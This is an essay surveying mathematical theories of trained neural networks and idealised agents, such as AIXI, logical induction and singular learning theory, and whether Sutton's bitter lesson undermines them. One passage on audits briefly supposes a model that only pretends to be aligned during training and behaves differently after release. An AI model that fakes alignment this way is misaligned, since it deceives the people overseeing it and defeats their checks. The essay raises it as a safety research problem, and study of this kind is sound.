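# Mathematical theories of trained neural networks and the bitter lesson

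## From ideal agents to trained networks

Mathematical theories of trained neural networks try to explain what a network becomes when people fit it to data instead of programming it by hand. The large language models behind current AI systems are networks of this kind. Several of the theories come from research on AI safety, where older work studied ideal agents, which reason and decide with no flaws, or as few as mathematics allows. Critics of that work often cite the bitter lesson, named after an essay on the history of AI by the computer scientist Rich Sutton. *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) argues that general methods which exploit growing computation outdo methods that rely on human knowledge of a domain. It is much less obvious what the lesson implies for theories of networks that already exist.

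### Ideal agents

Idealised agent theory lists what a good reasoner ought to do and looks for a mathematical object that does it, leaving aside how to build or train that object. Within AI safety, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, made this into a research programme. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) set out the programme's questions. Which possible worlds should an agent consider when it is itself part of the world? What makes one action the best available if the agent is a deterministic program that will only ever take one of them? How confident should a reasoner be in a mathematical claim it has not had time to check? On what grounds could it trust a successor smarter than itself?

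Soares and Fallenstein took computer chess as their model. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere mechanism could play the game, because no move follows of necessity from the position on the board. Claude Shannon's 1950 paper described an idealised solution, in which a program works backwards from the end of a tree of all possible continuations. Nobody can search the full tree, but it is hard to explain why a practical chess heuristic should work without having the tree in mind. Soares and Fallenstein wanted foundations of that sort for intelligence in general.

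The best-known ideal agent, AIXI, is older than MIRI's programme. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, defined it by combining Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction with the standard mathematics of sequential decisions. At each step the agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. AIXI considers every computer program that would have produced the history so far, gives a program of length ℓ bits the weight 2^(−ℓ), and takes the action with the highest expected total reward under those weights. A program ten bits shorter than another therefore counts 1,024 times as much, so AIXI has a strong and precisely defined preference for simple explanations. Hutter argued that no unbiased agent could be more intelligent, but AIXI is uncomputable. His cut-down version, which limits programs to length l and running time t, needs time on the order of t × 2^l, so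 each extra bit of permitted length doubles that time.

AIXI has another problem that more computing power would not fix. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, compare it to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses the buttons but is not in the game. A real agent is inside its environment and smaller than it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes one consequence. AIXI's hypotheses cover only environments that a program can, roughly speaking, compute. AIXI itself is outside that class, so its hypotheses exclude any world that contains a second AIXI.

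Logical induction is a theory of prediction, in particular of facts that follow from what one already knows. Ordinary probability theory does not allow doubt about such facts, so a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of any true statement about the digits of π as of 1 + 1 = 2. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market, where a share in a statement pays one dollar if the statement is true and nothing otherwise. Its criterion is, roughly, that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy and a limited tolerance for risk can earn unlimited profits by trading at those prices. A reasoner that meets the criterion has many desirable properties. For example, it learns to give a probability of about 10% to the claim that a far-off digit of π is a 7, if it has no efficient way to compute the digit. *Logical Induction*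 also gives an algorithm that meets the criterion, but describes it as "ultimately impractical".

For decisions, the example is functional decision theory. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) reduced it to one rule, that an agent should treat its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and choose the output that would have the best results. Suppose an agent and an exact psychological twin, in separate rooms, must each cooperate or defect. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Causal decision theory counts only what an act physically brings about, so it recommends defection, which earns an extra $1,000 whatever the twin does. Two agents who reason that way leave with $1,000 each. Under the functional rule, the agent reasons that both rooms contain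 the same function, cooperates, and leaves with $1,000,000. The theory's weak spot is what counts as the same function. Soares and Fallenstein had already asked what to do about a counterpart who runs the same algorithm in another programming language, or who matches the agent's choice only 98% of the time, and in 2019 Demski and Garrabrant still listed this kind of counterfactual among the open problems.

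None of the three results provides a machine that can be run on a practical problem. Shannon's full tree was not a practical way to play chess either, so it would be unfair to call this a failure by the programme's own standards. But the results are very different from the systems that companies later built.

### How training produces a network

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Write w for the whole list of them. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, characterise a deep learning system by four components: an architecture, which fixes the form of the function; a set of data; an objective that scores the network on the data; and a rule for changing the parameters. The usual objective is a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does. The basic rule is gradient descent:

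new w = old w − η × (gradient of the loss at old w)

For each parameter, the gradient gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. The learning rate η scales the step. For a network with one parameter w and the loss (w − 3)², the loss at w = 1 is 4 and the gradient is −4. With η = 0.1, the parameter moves to 1.4 and the loss drops to 2.56. Training a large model repeats this step many times, updating hundreds of billions of parameters each time. Each step uses only a small random batch of the data, which adds noise to the path.

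Language models learn mainly by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. The network receives the start of the text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual next token. The loss is 0.29 if that probability was 3/4 and 1.39 if it was 1/4. Developers then train the model further on chosen answers and on rewards, again by following gradients.

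Most language models use an architecture called the transformer. It turns each token of the input into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier positions in the text, and another part works on each position separately. Each layer adds the results of its computation to the vectors it receives. The running total at each token position is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the network converts it into probabilities for the next token.

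A network's parameters stay fixed once training ends, but its activations, which include the contents of the residual stream, change with every text it reads. Some theories of trained networks concern parameters and others concern activations, and evidence about one is not necessarily evidence about the other.

### Probabilities over parameters

Gradient descent ends at a single setting of the parameters w, while Bayesian statistics spreads probability over all settings. The prior is the distribution before any data arrive, and the posterior is the distribution afterwards. The posterior probability of each setting is its prior probability times the probability of the data under that setting, rescaled so that the posterior probabilities sum to one.

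In a simple example, a language has two tokens, a and b, and a model's only parameter, w, is the probability it assigns to a. The parameter can be 1/2 or 3/4, and each value has a prior probability of 50%. If the data are a, a, a, the sequence has probability 1/8 (0.125) under w = 1/2 and 27/64 (about 0.42) under w = 3/4. The posterior probabilities are therefore about 23% for w = 1/2 and 77% for w = 3/4.

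Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far a model's distribution Q lies from the true distribution P. For each possible outcome, take the logarithm of P's probability divided by Q's, and average these logarithms using the probabilities in P. If the two tokens are in truth equally likely and the model uses w = 3/4, the divergence is

½ ln(½ ÷ ¾) + ½ ln(½ ÷ ¼) ≈ −0.203 + 0.347 = 0.144

The KL divergence is zero only when the distributions agree, and it is not symmetric, since swapping P and Q changes it from 0.144 to 0.131. In training, it is the amount by which a model's average loss exceeds that of a perfect model. On data drawn from P, the model with w = 3/4 has an average loss of 0.837 and a perfect model has 0.693, a difference of 0.144. The remaining 0.693 comes from randomness in the data, which training cannot remove.

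The divergence also determines how quickly the posterior probability of a wrong setting falls. After three tokens, w = 3/4 had been the more probable setting, but after 100 tokens, half of them a, the odds against it are e to the power 14.4, or about 1.8 million to one. In a real network, however, enormous families of different settings can fit the data equally well, and the posterior is spread across them. Gradient descent also does not compute a posterior, so a theorem about the posterior needs further argument or an experiment before it applies to a trained network.

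### Starting from the trained system

Soares and Fallenstein wanted to understand formally both what problem an intelligent system should solve and why some practical system could be expected to solve it. They wrote that the second kind of understanding would have to wait until practical systems existed. MIRI similarly justified its choice to work on foundations by saying that little was known about how future systems would be designed. In July 2016, MIRI titled its overview paper "Agent Foundations" to distinguish that agenda from a newer, parallel one on advanced machine learning. It planned to spend about half its research time on the newer agenda.

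Researchers now know that advanced AI consists, roughly, of large networks, mostly transformers, trained by gradient descent. Theory can start from these networks, and Hoogland (2025), in *The Sweet Lesson*, named this as the main change for theorists of AI safety. The networks are also unusually easy to measure. Simon and colleagues point out that an experimenter can record every parameter, activation and gradient, and that the equation of motion is known because people wrote it. They see complexity as the obstacle to a theory, since nothing about the process is hidden.

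Studying real systems can also correct the mathematics of ideal ones. John Wentworth, an independent researcher, gave an example in AXRP's 2022 interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*. Certain theorems seem to imply that a trader from whom nobody can extract free money must be maximising some expected utility. Nobody can extract free money from an efficient market, but it doesn't maximise an expected utility. The rate at which a market will swap Apple shares for Google shares depends on which traders have gained wealth in the past, whereas the theorems tacitly assume that preferences don't depend on history. Wentworth still wants a theory of ideal agents, as the limiting case that real ones approach, but he expects to find it by studying real ones.

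Five lines of work take trained networks, or agents that some process has selected for success, as their object.

Singular learning theory, founded by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, studies models in which many parameter settings produce the same behaviour, which makes the standard statistical approximations fail. Its central quantity, the local learning coefficient, measures roughly how many directions in parameter space the data constrain near a trained solution. Timaeus, a research organisation that began in October 2023 with four people and about $145,000, brought the theory into AI safety. It first planned to study sudden transitions during training, and its founders acknowledged the risk that, although such transitions exist, nobody knew how common they were. By 2025 Timaeus had eight people and around $2.5 million for the year. Its leaders include Hoogland and Daniel Murfet, who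 gave up a tenured post in pure mathematics. In 2026 they joined researchers from the UK AI Security Institute to found Resolution, a larger organisation.

Computational mechanics is a branch of physics that studies how well a random process can be predicted and what an observer must remember of its past to predict it. It can be used to predict the geometry of a transformer's activations, and *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, by Shai, Marzen and colleagues, reports finding the predicted shapes. Adam Shai, a neuroscientist by training, and Paul Riechers, a physicist, founded Simplex to pursue this research, as they explain in AXRP's *Adam Shai and Paul Riechers on Computational Mechanics*. The Astera Institute funds them, according to Mahalingam's 2025 interview, *Understanding intelligence*.

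Wentworth and David Lorell developed the idea of natural latents. A natural latent is an unobserved variable that an observer could recover from any one of several parts of the world, and those parts are independent of one another once its value is known. Wentworth and Lorell hope that very different minds will settle on the same natural latents.

Another group of results is theorems about capable agents. They start from how well an agent performs and derive something it must contain, such as a model of its environment. Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind have proved results of this type, and Wentworth calls the wider strategy "selection theorems".

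Finally, coarse laws of training describe aggregate quantities such as the loss, rather than individual parameters. Simon, Kunin and their twelve co-authors want to gather these laws into a "learning mechanics", modeled on mechanics in physics.

A network can work without anyone building any of these theories into it. This distinguishes them from the hand-made chess knowledge and grammar rules that people usually have in mind when they invoke the bitter lesson, and it may be enough to exempt them. But each theory also assumes that some fairly compact mathematics captures what matters in a system whose contents no human wrote. Idealised agent theory relied on an assumption that looks uncomfortably similar, so the newer theories may be exposed to the bitter lesson in the way that idealised agent theory is said to be.

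## What the bitter lesson claims

Sutton begins with the price of computation, which has fallen exponentially for decades. He wrote that most AI researchers work as though their computing power will never grow, in which case adding human knowledge to a program is almost the only way to improve it. But in slightly more time than a typical research project takes, far more computation becomes available, and programs that can use it overtake those that people improved by hand. Sutton bases the rest of his argument on the history of AI.

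### Chess, Go, speech and vision

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching many moves ahead on special hardware. Most computer-chess researchers had been trying to put human understanding of the game into their programs. Dismayed by the result, they objected that brute force was not a general strategy and that people don't play that way.

Go followed the same pattern twenty years later. Researchers had put enormous effort into avoiding search by using human knowledge or special features of the game. In Sutton's view, all of that effort proved irrelevant, or worse, once others applied search effectively at scale. The winning programs also played against themselves to learn a value function, which estimates how well a position will turn out for the player.

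In the 1970s, DARPA, the US military's research agency, sponsored a speech recognition competition. Some entrants relied on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a process that moves between unseen states and produces an observable signal at each step. These statistical methods used much more computation and won. Deep learning later relied even less on human knowledge and used much more data.

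Early researchers in computer vision looked for edges, "generalized cylinders" (simple solids that combine to form an object) or SIFT features, which are hand-designed descriptions of distinctive image patches. Neural networks replaced all of these. By Sutton's account, modern networks kept only certain invariances and convolution, in which the same small filter scans every part of the image. Even convolution later proved unnecessary. Nottingham, in *The Bitter Lesson Six Years On*, points to the Vision Transformer of 2020, which lets every patch of an image attend to every other. It set a new record once its developers trained it on more than 300 million images. The Wikipedia article *Bitter lesson* cites a study that found "a strong adherence to the core principles" of the lesson in twenty years of papers from a leading vision conference.

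Sutton drew four observations from this history. Researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their agents. This always helps in the short term and satisfies the researcher. In the long run, the gains level off, and the built-in knowledge even hinders further progress. Breakthroughs eventually come from the opposite approach of scaling up computation through search and learning.

### The method claim and the complexity claim

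The essay closes with two general points, which are easy to run together although they have different subjects and different evidence.

The method claim is that designers should build in general methods that keep improving as more computation becomes available, and leave out what they know about the domain. Search and learning are the two methods that seem to improve this way without limit. All four cases are direct evidence for the claim, because in each one systems that relied on general methods outperformed systems that relied on domain knowledge.

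Sutton's complexity claim is about the contents of minds, which he called "tremendously, irredeemably complex". He argued that we should stop looking for simple ways to think about them, such as simple ways to think about space, objects, multiple agents or symmetries, because all these belong to the outside world, which is arbitrary and endlessly complicated.

The four cases support the complexity claim much more weakly. Chess programs built on hand-written knowledge lost to programs that relied on search, so writing the knowledge down was a poor way to get a strong program. But what a strong program has learned may still have a simple description, either one that nobody has found or one that learning finds more easily than people do. Someone could therefore accept the method claim and reject the complexity claim. Sutton himself moves from one claim to the other, although describing a mind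 is a different activity from building one. He tells researchers to stop seeking simple ways to *think* about the contents of minds, and explains that such contents should not be *built in*.

The complexity claim also applies only to the contents of minds. Sutton asks researchers to build in "only the meta-methods that can find and capture this arbitrary complexity", and he wants agents that can discover as people do rather than contain what people have discovered. A theory of how such a meta-method works, including what it tends to find and how fast, would be a theory of discovery, and nothing in the essay implies that it must be complicated.

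Sutton himself is looking for general principles. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) outlines his design for a general agent, in which every component learns continually and the agent keeps creating new abstractions of states and of stretches of time. In July 2026 he restated the lesson at a conference in China. Hu Hanyan's *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿* (2026) reports him as saying that researchers should look for the basic principles underlying intelligence and not let the particular contents of human minds mislead them. So it would be odd to cite him against principled theories of agents in general.

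### How far the history generalises

Deep Blue relied more on expert knowledge than the essay suggests. Michael Nielsen, a self-described outsider, calls it a hybrid of search and expert knowledge in his rough notes on the essay. He points out that the machine evaluated about 200 million positions per second at its peak, but scored them with roughly 8,000 features, many of which came from chess experts. For example, a rook whose file was blocked by a pawn received about half the value of a clear file if that pawn might capture an enemy pawn. According to the machine's designers, this rule was critical in the second game against Kasparov.

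Nielsen accepts that later systems fit the lesson better. DeepMind's AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess, Go and shogi, and learned to play them better than any human. He objects to Sutton's word "ultimately", which could mean five years or a hundred. He guesses, while admitting he has no evidence, that AlphaZero's approach would have lost badly to Deep Blue on 1997 hardware. If so, someone choosing a method in 1997 would have done well to ignore the lesson.

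Chess has since produced another disputed case. Breunig's *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* (2025) describes how the developers of Stockfish, a conventional chess program, borrowed the deep-learning techniques of a rival called Leela. They trained a network hundreds of times smaller than Leela's best, added it to their own very efficient search, and overtook Leela. Stockfish improved because a learned evaluation replaced one that people had written, and the rest of its strength comes from search. Learning and search are the two methods Sutton favours, so the case fits the lesson, although Breunig counts it as evidence against it. The case does refute the cruder idea that the biggest network always wins.

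A more serious exception comes from physics. In lattice field theory, physicists represent a quantum field by its values on a grid of points in space and time, and they need many typical examples of the whole field. Nielsen quotes the physicist Kyle Cranmer, who says some of these problems are nearly hopeless for ordinary deep learning. They become workable when designers build the symmetries of the physics, meaning the transformations that leave it unchanged, into the network. Without these symmetries, a network seems to need far more data and computation, perhaps exponentially more. DeepMind's Danilo Rezende agreed, and suggested that the lesson applies more where knowledge of the domain is weak or hard to express mathematically.

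The shortage of data makes this plausible. Kanwar, in *Generative AI for LQCD*, reports that the lattice theory of the strong nuclear force has on the order of 1,000 existing samples at the finest resolution, each with about 10 billion components. The Vision Transformer worked without convolution after training on 300 million images, far more than the number of lattice fields available. But physicists know the symmetries and the probability distribution that the samples should follow. A learning system can improve on a chess expert's rule of thumb, such as the value of a blocked rook, but a network that learned an exact symmetry from data could at best rediscover it. Sutton lists symmetries among the things to leave out, so this is a counterexample, at least at present levels of data and computation.

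Nielsen adds cases from outside AI. Programmers write explicit instructions for operating systems and pocket calculators, and human insight into algorithms has improved the factoring of large numbers far more than faster hardware has. AI systems now write a lot of code, but that code still works by explicit rules. Nielsen thinks that dismissing these cases as "not AI" avoids the difficulty by definition, because it reserves the name "AI" for problems where human understanding has failed.

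Breunig also notices that all four of Sutton's fields have goals that are easy to score. A chess game has a winner, a transcript either matches the words spoken or doesn't, and people can label most pictures. Many organisations can't say clearly what they are trying to achieve, and when they adopt a metric, people learn to game it. Search and learning need something to optimise, so the history of chess and speech is a poor guide to problems where nobody has a good score. Several of MIRI's questions are like this. It is hard to see what score an agent could use to check that it was right to trust a successor smarter than itself.

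### Sutton's doubts about language models

People often cite *The Bitter Lesson* as a reason to scale up large language models. But when Dwarkesh Patel raised this with Sutton, who wrote the essay, in the interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), Sutton called it "an interesting question" whether the models are an instance of the lesson. They use massive computation, but they are also a way of putting in human knowledge, because they learn from text that people wrote, and the supply of that text is limited. Sutton expects language models to be overtaken by systems that learn from their own experience, by acting and seeing what happens, which would be another instance of the bitter lesson.

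Patel asked why developers couldn't start with a language model and add learning from experience. Sutton agreed that this is possible in principle. He said that researchers could also have started from human knowledge in every earlier case, but that in practice this always turned out badly, perhaps because people get locked into their first approach.

He has kept to this position. MIT's student newspaper, The Tech (2026), reports that he calls large-scale pretraining and language models a "dead end" for superintelligence. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 interview about his new company, Oak Lab, he estimates that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. His criticism is narrower than these remarks suggest, though. According to The Decoder, he credits AlphaProof, which works in mathematics, and the programming tool Claude Code with "true creativity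 and true discovery". Systems like these can evaluate their output, because a checker can verify proof steps and programs can be run against tests. Developers now also train language models on rewards from such checks, so it is unclear how many current systems his criticism still covers.

Rogers (2026) argues in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* that scaling has made language models more dependent on human handiwork. A program that plays Go can generate as many games as it needs, choose where to explore, and get equally good information from all of them, but text has to come from people, and its quality depends on why they wrote it. Developers who once wrote hundreds of patterns now collect hundreds of examples of each pattern. Beren Millidge, quoted in Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, makes a similar comparison. AI companies spend billions of dollars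 on experts who write questions and worked answers, which reminds Millidge of the era of expert systems, when companies paid specialists to turn their reasoning into code.

Whether language models confirm the bitter lesson depends on what counts as building in knowledge. Sutton's 2019 essay was about what researchers put into their programs, and by that standard the models are a major success for general methods. If knowledge in the training data also counts, they are the most successful exception so far. In *The Bitter Lesson's Bitter Lesson*, Trask defends using such knowledge because an agent that discarded everything people and evolution had learned would need an enormous amount of computation to relearn it.

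### The argument against agent theory

In the essay *Why We Stopped Using the Mathematics That Works*, a writer who posts as slygent complained that AI had abandoned decision theory although nobody had refuted it. A commenter on Hacker News replied that slygent was "annoyed at the Bitter Lesson". In *Reflections on AI's Bitter Lesson and the Decline of Decision Theory*, slygent recalls never having read Sutton's essay at the time.

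The comment compresses an argument that needs at least five premises:

1. In the long run, general methods that exploit computation beat methods that rely on built-in human knowledge.
2. Advanced AI will come from those general methods.
3. Principled agent theory is human knowledge of the losing kind, so it won't help anyone build advanced AI.
4. Search and learning produce minds too complex for a simple theory to describe, so agent theory won't describe advanced AI either.
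5. A theory of agents is worthless unless it helps to build advanced AI or describes it.

These premises would imply that principled agent theory is worthless. The rule about general methods is Sutton's, and the premise about complex minds comes from his claim about complexity. The other two premises, about what kind of knowledge agent theory is and what makes a theory worth having, are not in his essay. Sutton also expects advanced AI to come from general methods, but he doesn't treat the lesson as a law. He told Patel that it is an observation about seventy years of history and need not hold for the next seventy.

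The methods that lost in Sutton's examples all relied on knowledge of a particular domain, such as facts about rooks, phonemes or edges. AIXI contains no such knowledge and relies on learning and search, so it fits the spirit of Sutton's argument. But it uses computation very inefficiently. Each extra bit of program length doubles the running time of even Hutter's cut-down version, so a computer a million times faster would extend the search by only 20 bits. Nielsen guesses that the price of computation might fall by about that factor over the next few decades. The method claim therefore does count against AIXI as a design, because AIXI scales poorly.

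The recent record of mathematics in machine learning is better support for the premise. According to The Gradient's *Shape, Symmetries, and Structure*, carefully designed, mathematically principled architectures have brought only marginal improvements, while large-scale engineering has produced remarkable new abilities that existing theory did not predict. This is evidence against expecting elegant mathematics to yield better systems. However, it concerns mathematics that people used to design systems, and logical induction and functional decision theory were never designs for a product.

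Slygent's essay *The Bitter Lesson Has No Utility Function* (March 2026) argues that decision theory belongs to neither of Sutton's camps. On Hacker News, a user called PaulHoule objected that the essay was defending a boundary that doesn't exist, and that decision theory links computation to action whether the computation is hand-written or learned. PaulHoule's example was a model that predicts market prices, which becomes a trading strategy when someone combines it with the Kelly rule for sizing bets. For a bet that either doubles the stake or loses it, and that wins with probability p, the Kelly rule is to stake a fraction 2p − 1 of one's money, which is 20% when p = 0.6. The rule works the same way whether p comes from an expert or from a neural network.

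This objection helps slygent more than it hurts. If decision theory can be applied to either kind of system, it doesn't become obsolete when one kind beats the other. It could still become redundant if large networks learned to make good decisions without being given the rule. Even then, it might serve as a benchmark. *Separating the whack from the chaff in critiques of decision theory* (2025) defends the ideal Bayesian decision-maker as a benchmark because its expected performance is an upper bound on everyone else's. Benchmarking is a different use from building systems or describing them, so the premise that only those two uses matter is false as it stands.

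Writers on AI alignment have drawn a different moral from the lesson. Nate Soares, who co-wrote MIRI's 2014 agenda, opened *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023) by saying that AI "used to be a science". In his account, researchers once tried and failed to work out a theory of cognition, and their successors train enormous networks without trying to understand minds. Soares accepts the method claim as a forecast that the fastest route to more powerful systems will probably continue to reveal little about how they work. But he thinks the lesson still leaves something to learn about how AI systems solve problems internally, and that without a science of this, humanity's chances of aligning AI smarter than itself are poor.

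He also partly accepts the complexity claim. He expects the inside of a language model to be "an incredible mess" of hacks and coincidences. Unlike Sutton, he thinks people could untangle it, and he worries that doing so would make the systems more capable before it made them safer. Some readers rejected his account of AI's history. One commenter, following a point by Shankar Sivarajan, found it strange to say that AI became less scientific just when researchers had working machine intelligence to study. The commenter said the Wright brothers had discovered that much of the accepted wisdom about aerodynamics was wrong, and had built their own database of measurements.

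Soares said what would persuade him that people understood these systems. They would write small programs by hand that do part of what trained networks do and that nobody had known how to write before. They would also predict strange failures instead of finding them by trial and error.

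## Whether the lesson reaches theories that only describe

Soares's test of hand-written programs would turn an understanding of networks back into a way of building them, but people can also understand a system without using that knowledge to build anything. Deep Blue's designers wrote a rule about blocked rooks into their machine, and it plays worse if the rule is wrong. Suppose somebody examined AlphaZero after training and concluded that it values blocked rooks in the same way. That conclusion would be knowledge about AlphaZero rather than part of it, so a mistake in it would not change how AlphaZero plays.

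### The case for escape

The evidence for the bitter lesson comes from contests between ways of building programs. Theories that only describe trained networks, such as a theory of how AlphaZero works, don't compete in these contests, so they have no record of losing them. The wording of Sutton's essay also favours exempting them, since his warnings are about what researchers build into their agents. He complains that building in our discoveries makes it "harder to see how the discovering process can be done", which suggests that he would like to see how it is done.

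The success of general methods has also created a need for theories that describe trained networks. "Neural networks aren't built; they're grown," according to *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), so researchers typically don't know how their own models perform a task. The paper compares interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, to a physicist's study of the weather. A theory of this kind doesn't compete with the networks it describes, just as a meteorologist's equations don't compete with the weather.

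They do compete for the meteorologist's time, and Sutton made a similar point about AI research: "Time spent on one is time not spent on the other." If the only goal is more capable AI, time spent on theory may be wasted. That is a reason for some people not to work on theory, but it doesn't affect whether the work can succeed.

### The steam engine

Thermodynamics is the usual example of a theory that came after the engineering. Simon and colleagues point out that steam engines helped to motivate it and that it went on to explain much more than engines. Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, develops the comparison using a boiler explosion that killed ten people on a steamboat at Norwich in 1817. A parliamentary committee recommended safety valves, pressure tests, and wrought iron instead of cast iron. A deeper understanding of heat came decades later. Hoogland thinks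 AI is at the earlier stage, with tests for dangerous capabilities in place of pressure tests. AI also has scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size, data and computation. They resemble the gas laws before anyone had explained them.

The history does show that compact mathematics can describe something people developed by tinkering. James Watt roughly doubled the efficiency of the steam engine in the 1760s by condensing the steam in a separate vessel. More than fifty years later, Sadi Carnot asked how much work any engine could get out of a given amount of heat. In modern form, the answer is

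maximum efficiency = 1 − (T_cold ÷ T_hot)

where the temperatures are in kelvin. With a boiler at 100°C (373 K) and a condenser at 40°C (313 K), no engine can turn more than 16% of its heat into work. With the boiler at 180°C (453 K), the limit rises to 31%. The formula contains nothing about pistons, valves or fuel. It helps engineers by telling them why hotter boilers are worth the trouble, and what no amount of tinkering will achieve.

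The analogy is weaker as an argument about safety. Wrought iron, safety valves and pressure tests didn't depend on thermodynamics, so the Norwich story supports practical precautions at least as much as theory. Engineers could learn from explosions, but *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* argues that a theory of AI minds will at some point have to work on the first high-stakes attempt. Newtonian mechanics passed a thousand tests, yet anyone who used it to send a payload to a distant planet at close to the speed of light would miss.

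Steam is also a favorable example, because a technology can work very well without an equivalent of Carnot's formula. Farmers bred better crops for thousands of years before anyone knew about genes, and the science that eventually explained their results is full of facts about particular genes.

The most important difference between thermodynamics and a theory of trained networks is what each averages over. Thermodynamics can average over steam molecules because they are much alike and their individual histories don't affect the engine. A trained network's parameters hold what it has learned, so averages over them might predict its loss very well and still reveal nothing about whether it will deceive someone.

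### Short theories of long files

Taken literally, the complexity claim already applies to theories that only describe, because it is a warning against simple ways of thinking about minds, and a theory that describes a mind is a way of thinking about it.

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) make the same objection to reverse-engineering networks by finding the neurons and circuits responsible for each task. The parameters of an advanced model fill terabytes, while a person can work with an explanation of perhaps a paragraph, or about a kilobyte. If a paragraph were enough to explain the model, they argue, the model could probably have been far smaller. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said that if simple rules could decide whether an image contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved ages ago.

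A counting argument supports them. A kilobyte is 8,000 bits, so there are 2^8,000 possible explanations of that length. There are 2^(8 trillion) possible one-terabyte files, so nearly all of them have no complete description that fits in a kilobyte. A trained network is far from a random file, but it would have to be extraordinarily orderly to have a complete description that short.

The argument rules out short *complete* descriptions, but not short answers to particular questions, such as how much the loss will fall if the data double. Similarly, anybody with a gauge can measure the pressure of a litre of air, though nobody can list the positions of its molecules. Hendrycks and Hiscott accept this, so they are objecting to one style of description. They recommend that researchers begin with higher-level patterns, such as patterns of activity across many neurons, just as meteorologists don't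 start from molecules.

*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* argues more optimistically that networks are "closed, deterministic systems that we designed and built ourselves", which ought to make them comparatively easy to understand. People did design the architecture and the training rule, but nobody designed what the network learned. Given the same code, data and random seed, a developer could in principle reproduce a network's parameters exactly, and nearly all of that information is in the data, because the code is short. A theory of how training works can therefore stay compact by treating the data as an input, but a theory of what the network has learned has to deal with whatever complexity the data contain. Simon and colleagues concede that meaningful functions are hard to describe mathematically. Nobody can write down a function that tells dogs from cats by their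 pixels, and they say this difficulty is why people invented deep learning.

Hendrycks and Hiscott have a better argument about rare cases. A summary keeps the main pattern and drops the exceptions, but safety problems often come from exceptions. The comparison with a gas doesn't answer this argument, because an engineer can ignore one odd molecule, while a safety researcher may not be able to ignore one odd circuit. The complexity claim therefore remains a serious objection to theories of learned content, and it becomes more serious as people need more detail.

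### Putting a theory to use

A theory meant to make AI safer must eventually change how developers train a model or how they decide whether to release it. It then competes with other methods of doing the same job. Hoogland says that every alignment technique in practice is an existing deep-learning technique with different data. For example, pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token of internet text, and safety training does the same with examples of good behaviour. On this view, alignment depends on choosing the right data, and Hoogland hopes for a theory good enough for developers to design data that will produce chosen values. A developer without such a theory can search for good data by trying many mixtures, testing the results and keeping the best, and this search improves with computation.

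Goodfire, which develops interpretability tools, believes it can use theory without losing out to methods that rely on more computation. Its *Intentionally designing the future of AI* gives the example of a model that trains on sums written in pirate-speak and would normally learn both arithmetic and a habit of talking like a pirate. The method splits the gradient from each text into labelled components, finds those that belong to the pirate style, and keeps the model from learning them. Goodfire places this on the "right side of the Bitter Lesson" because nobody writes rules of thumb into the network and the extra computation goes into the gradient step, the most general part of training.

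This point has some merit. The losing programs in chess and speech contained people's ideas about *how* to do the task, whereas in the pirate example people decide only *what* the model should learn, and gradient descent still works out how to add. However, the obvious version of the method, deleting the pirate directions from the gradient, fails because the model learns the style another way. Goodfire reports that other algorithms avoid this problem, but it has a commercial interest in the answer, and such tools have a mixed record overall. Hendrycks and Hiscott mention one that did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

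Theory may have better prospects in audits. Search needs a score, and Hoogland points out that two models can behave identically in training and differently after release, for instance because one was only pretending to be aligned. Trial and error on the training score cannot distinguish these models, but a theory that connected internal structure to later behaviour might. The lack of a suitable score also makes it hard to check the theory's predictions. Researchers can plant a flaw in a model and see whether an audit finds it, but a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arose by itself.

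### The describer's preferences

Early vision researchers looked for edges and cylinders because people find it natural to think about shapes that way. People who study networks could be making the same mistake. Simon and colleagues list four assumptions that interpretability researchers often leave unstated:

- Features, the properties a network represents, correspond to directions in the space of activations.
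- Each feature or circuit sits in a particular subset of the network's components.
- Each one matters for only a small fraction of inputs.
- Complicated computations are combinations of simpler modules.

Any of these may be true, but all of them would also be very convenient. Hendrycks and Hiscott suspect that the field attracts "neats", an old name for AI researchers who like tidy theories. They cite saliency maps, which are supposed to highlight the parts of an image that matter most to a network's decision. The maps looked sensible, but a 2020 paper found that they barely changed when the experimenters replaced layers of the network with random values, so they can't have shown much of what the network had learned. In another case, a neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to a clear pattern, but the pattern vanished when researchers tried a different set of sentences.

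These failures also show how describing a system differs from building one. A false assumption built into a program limits what the program can do, and more computation may not remove the limit. A false description doesn't change the network, so experimenters can check it against the network, as they did successfully by randomising the layers. But this only helps if people run good tests, and they have little reason to test an attractive description.

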